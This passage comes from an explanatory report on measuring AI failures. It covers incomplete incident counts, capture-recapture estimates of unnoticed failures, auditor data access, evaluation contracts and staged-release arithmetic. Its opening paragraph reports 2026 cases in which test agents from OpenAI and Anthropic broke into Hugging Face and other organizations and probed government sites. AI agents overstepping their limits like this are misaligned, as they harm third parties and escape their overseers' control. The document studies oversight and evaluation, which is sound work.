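Several events in 2026 show how incomplete such counts can be. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed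 those breaches on 30 July, from tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes incidents from the summer that OpenAI made public in late September.

A count of Anthropic's published incidents at the end of June would have been zero for a period later found to include breaches. The later figures are also lower bounds, because they leave out undiscovered incidents. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches happened during the companies' own tests, which staff probably watch more closely than they can watch millions of customers.

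### Estimating what nobody noticed

If two independent channels look for failures, the overlap between them can indicate how many both missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose users report 60 failures, an automated monitor finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitor found a third of the failures that users reported. If it found a third of all failures, there were

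$$\frac{60 \times 50}{20} = 150$$

The two lists contain 90 different failures, so about 60 went unnoticed.

The estimate is too low when both channels find the same easy cases. Suppose there are 100 obvious failures and 400 subtle ones, and each channel finds half of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Each then finds 70 failures, with about 26 in common, which gives an estimate of 188 when the true number is 500. A failure that neither channel could detect, such as a false statement that the user believes and the monitor doesn't flag, doesn't affect the estimate. The estimate will be too high if users report mainly from the phone app and the monitor covers mainly the website, because the overlap will be small.

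Random checks of cases that neither channel flagged avoid the assumption of independence, provided that reviewers can recognize a failure. Rare failures require many checks, since a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear only about three times in 30,000 checks.

### Who can see the usage data

Random checks require access to the conversations, and often only the company knows the number of uses. Vadlamani and colleagues list the access that different auditors typically have. A company's own teams can examine the model, its training data and its logs. Outside auditors whom the company trusts get part of this access, and regulators get part or all of it. Independent researchers and users can generally only send inputs and read the replies.

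An independent researcher can therefore measure how often a chat system fails on the researcher's own questions, but not how often people ask such questions. Public collections of conversations such as WildChat provide only part of this missing information. Lin and colleagues see a dilemma here, because the people with the best data are also the least independent. Lin and colleagues would keep companies involved in evaluation, since nobody else has the necessary information, but ask them to explain how they collected it and to allow outside checks.

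Their proposal is an "evaluation contract", a statement of what has to be true for data from use to support a claim. Consider a company that says its assistant gives fewer wrong medical answers than a rival's. It would have to state:

1. What counts as a wrong answer, and why that measures the ability in question.
2. How many medical questions each assistant received.
3. Which users, languages and kinds of question the claim covers.
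4. How it found the errors, and which ones its method would miss.
5. How it chose the comparison, and who else can check the data.

Lin and colleagues also advise companies to decide before release what to record, because data that was not recorded may be impossible to reconstruct later. The contract is only a proposal, and they offer no evidence that it improves evaluations, but it would make a missing denominator immediately obvious.

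Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous audits that estimate the risk of a system violating stated limits, such as a maximum rate of unsafe replies. People first have to agree on those limits. The researchers recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica called it unfair because it produced false alarms more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for different groups. More data would not have settled which of these standards the program should meet.

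### Staged release

A developer can limit the harm from unknown errors by releasing a system to a few users first and expanding only if it performs well. Suppose the first 10,000 uses produce no serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, so a second stage of 100,000 uses should produce at most about 30 serious failures. If it produces none, the bound falls to 0.003%, and a third stage of a million uses should again produce at most about 30.

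If each stage is $k$ times as large as the last, the developer risks about $3k$ failures per stage. Going from 10,000 uses to a billion takes five more stages if each is ten times as large as the last, and 17 if each is twice as large. At one week per stage, the faster schedule takes five weeks and risks about 30 failures per stage, while the slower one takes about four months and risks about six. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to release quickly, which makes the slower schedule harder to keep.

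The calculation assumes that the developer will notice a failure before the next stage begins. If failures usually take two months to be noticed, a week without reports is little evidence that none occurred, and each stage has to last longer than two months.

Using a trial to predict the error rate after full release also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, and they often don't. Suppose a system gets 1% of programmers' requests wrong and 6% of everyone else's. If 90% of the early users are programmers, the error rate in the trial is 1.5%. If programmers make up only 20% of users after the full release, it rises to 5%.

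Choosing early users at random from everyone waiting for access would make them more representative of that group, and comparing them with those still waiting would turn the release into a trial. But random selection can't include people who only hear about the system once it is popular, or uses that nobody has invented yet. People who want to misuse the system may need months to work out how. Early users who check every answer may stop after a hundred good ones, so mistakes they would once have caught begin to cause harm.
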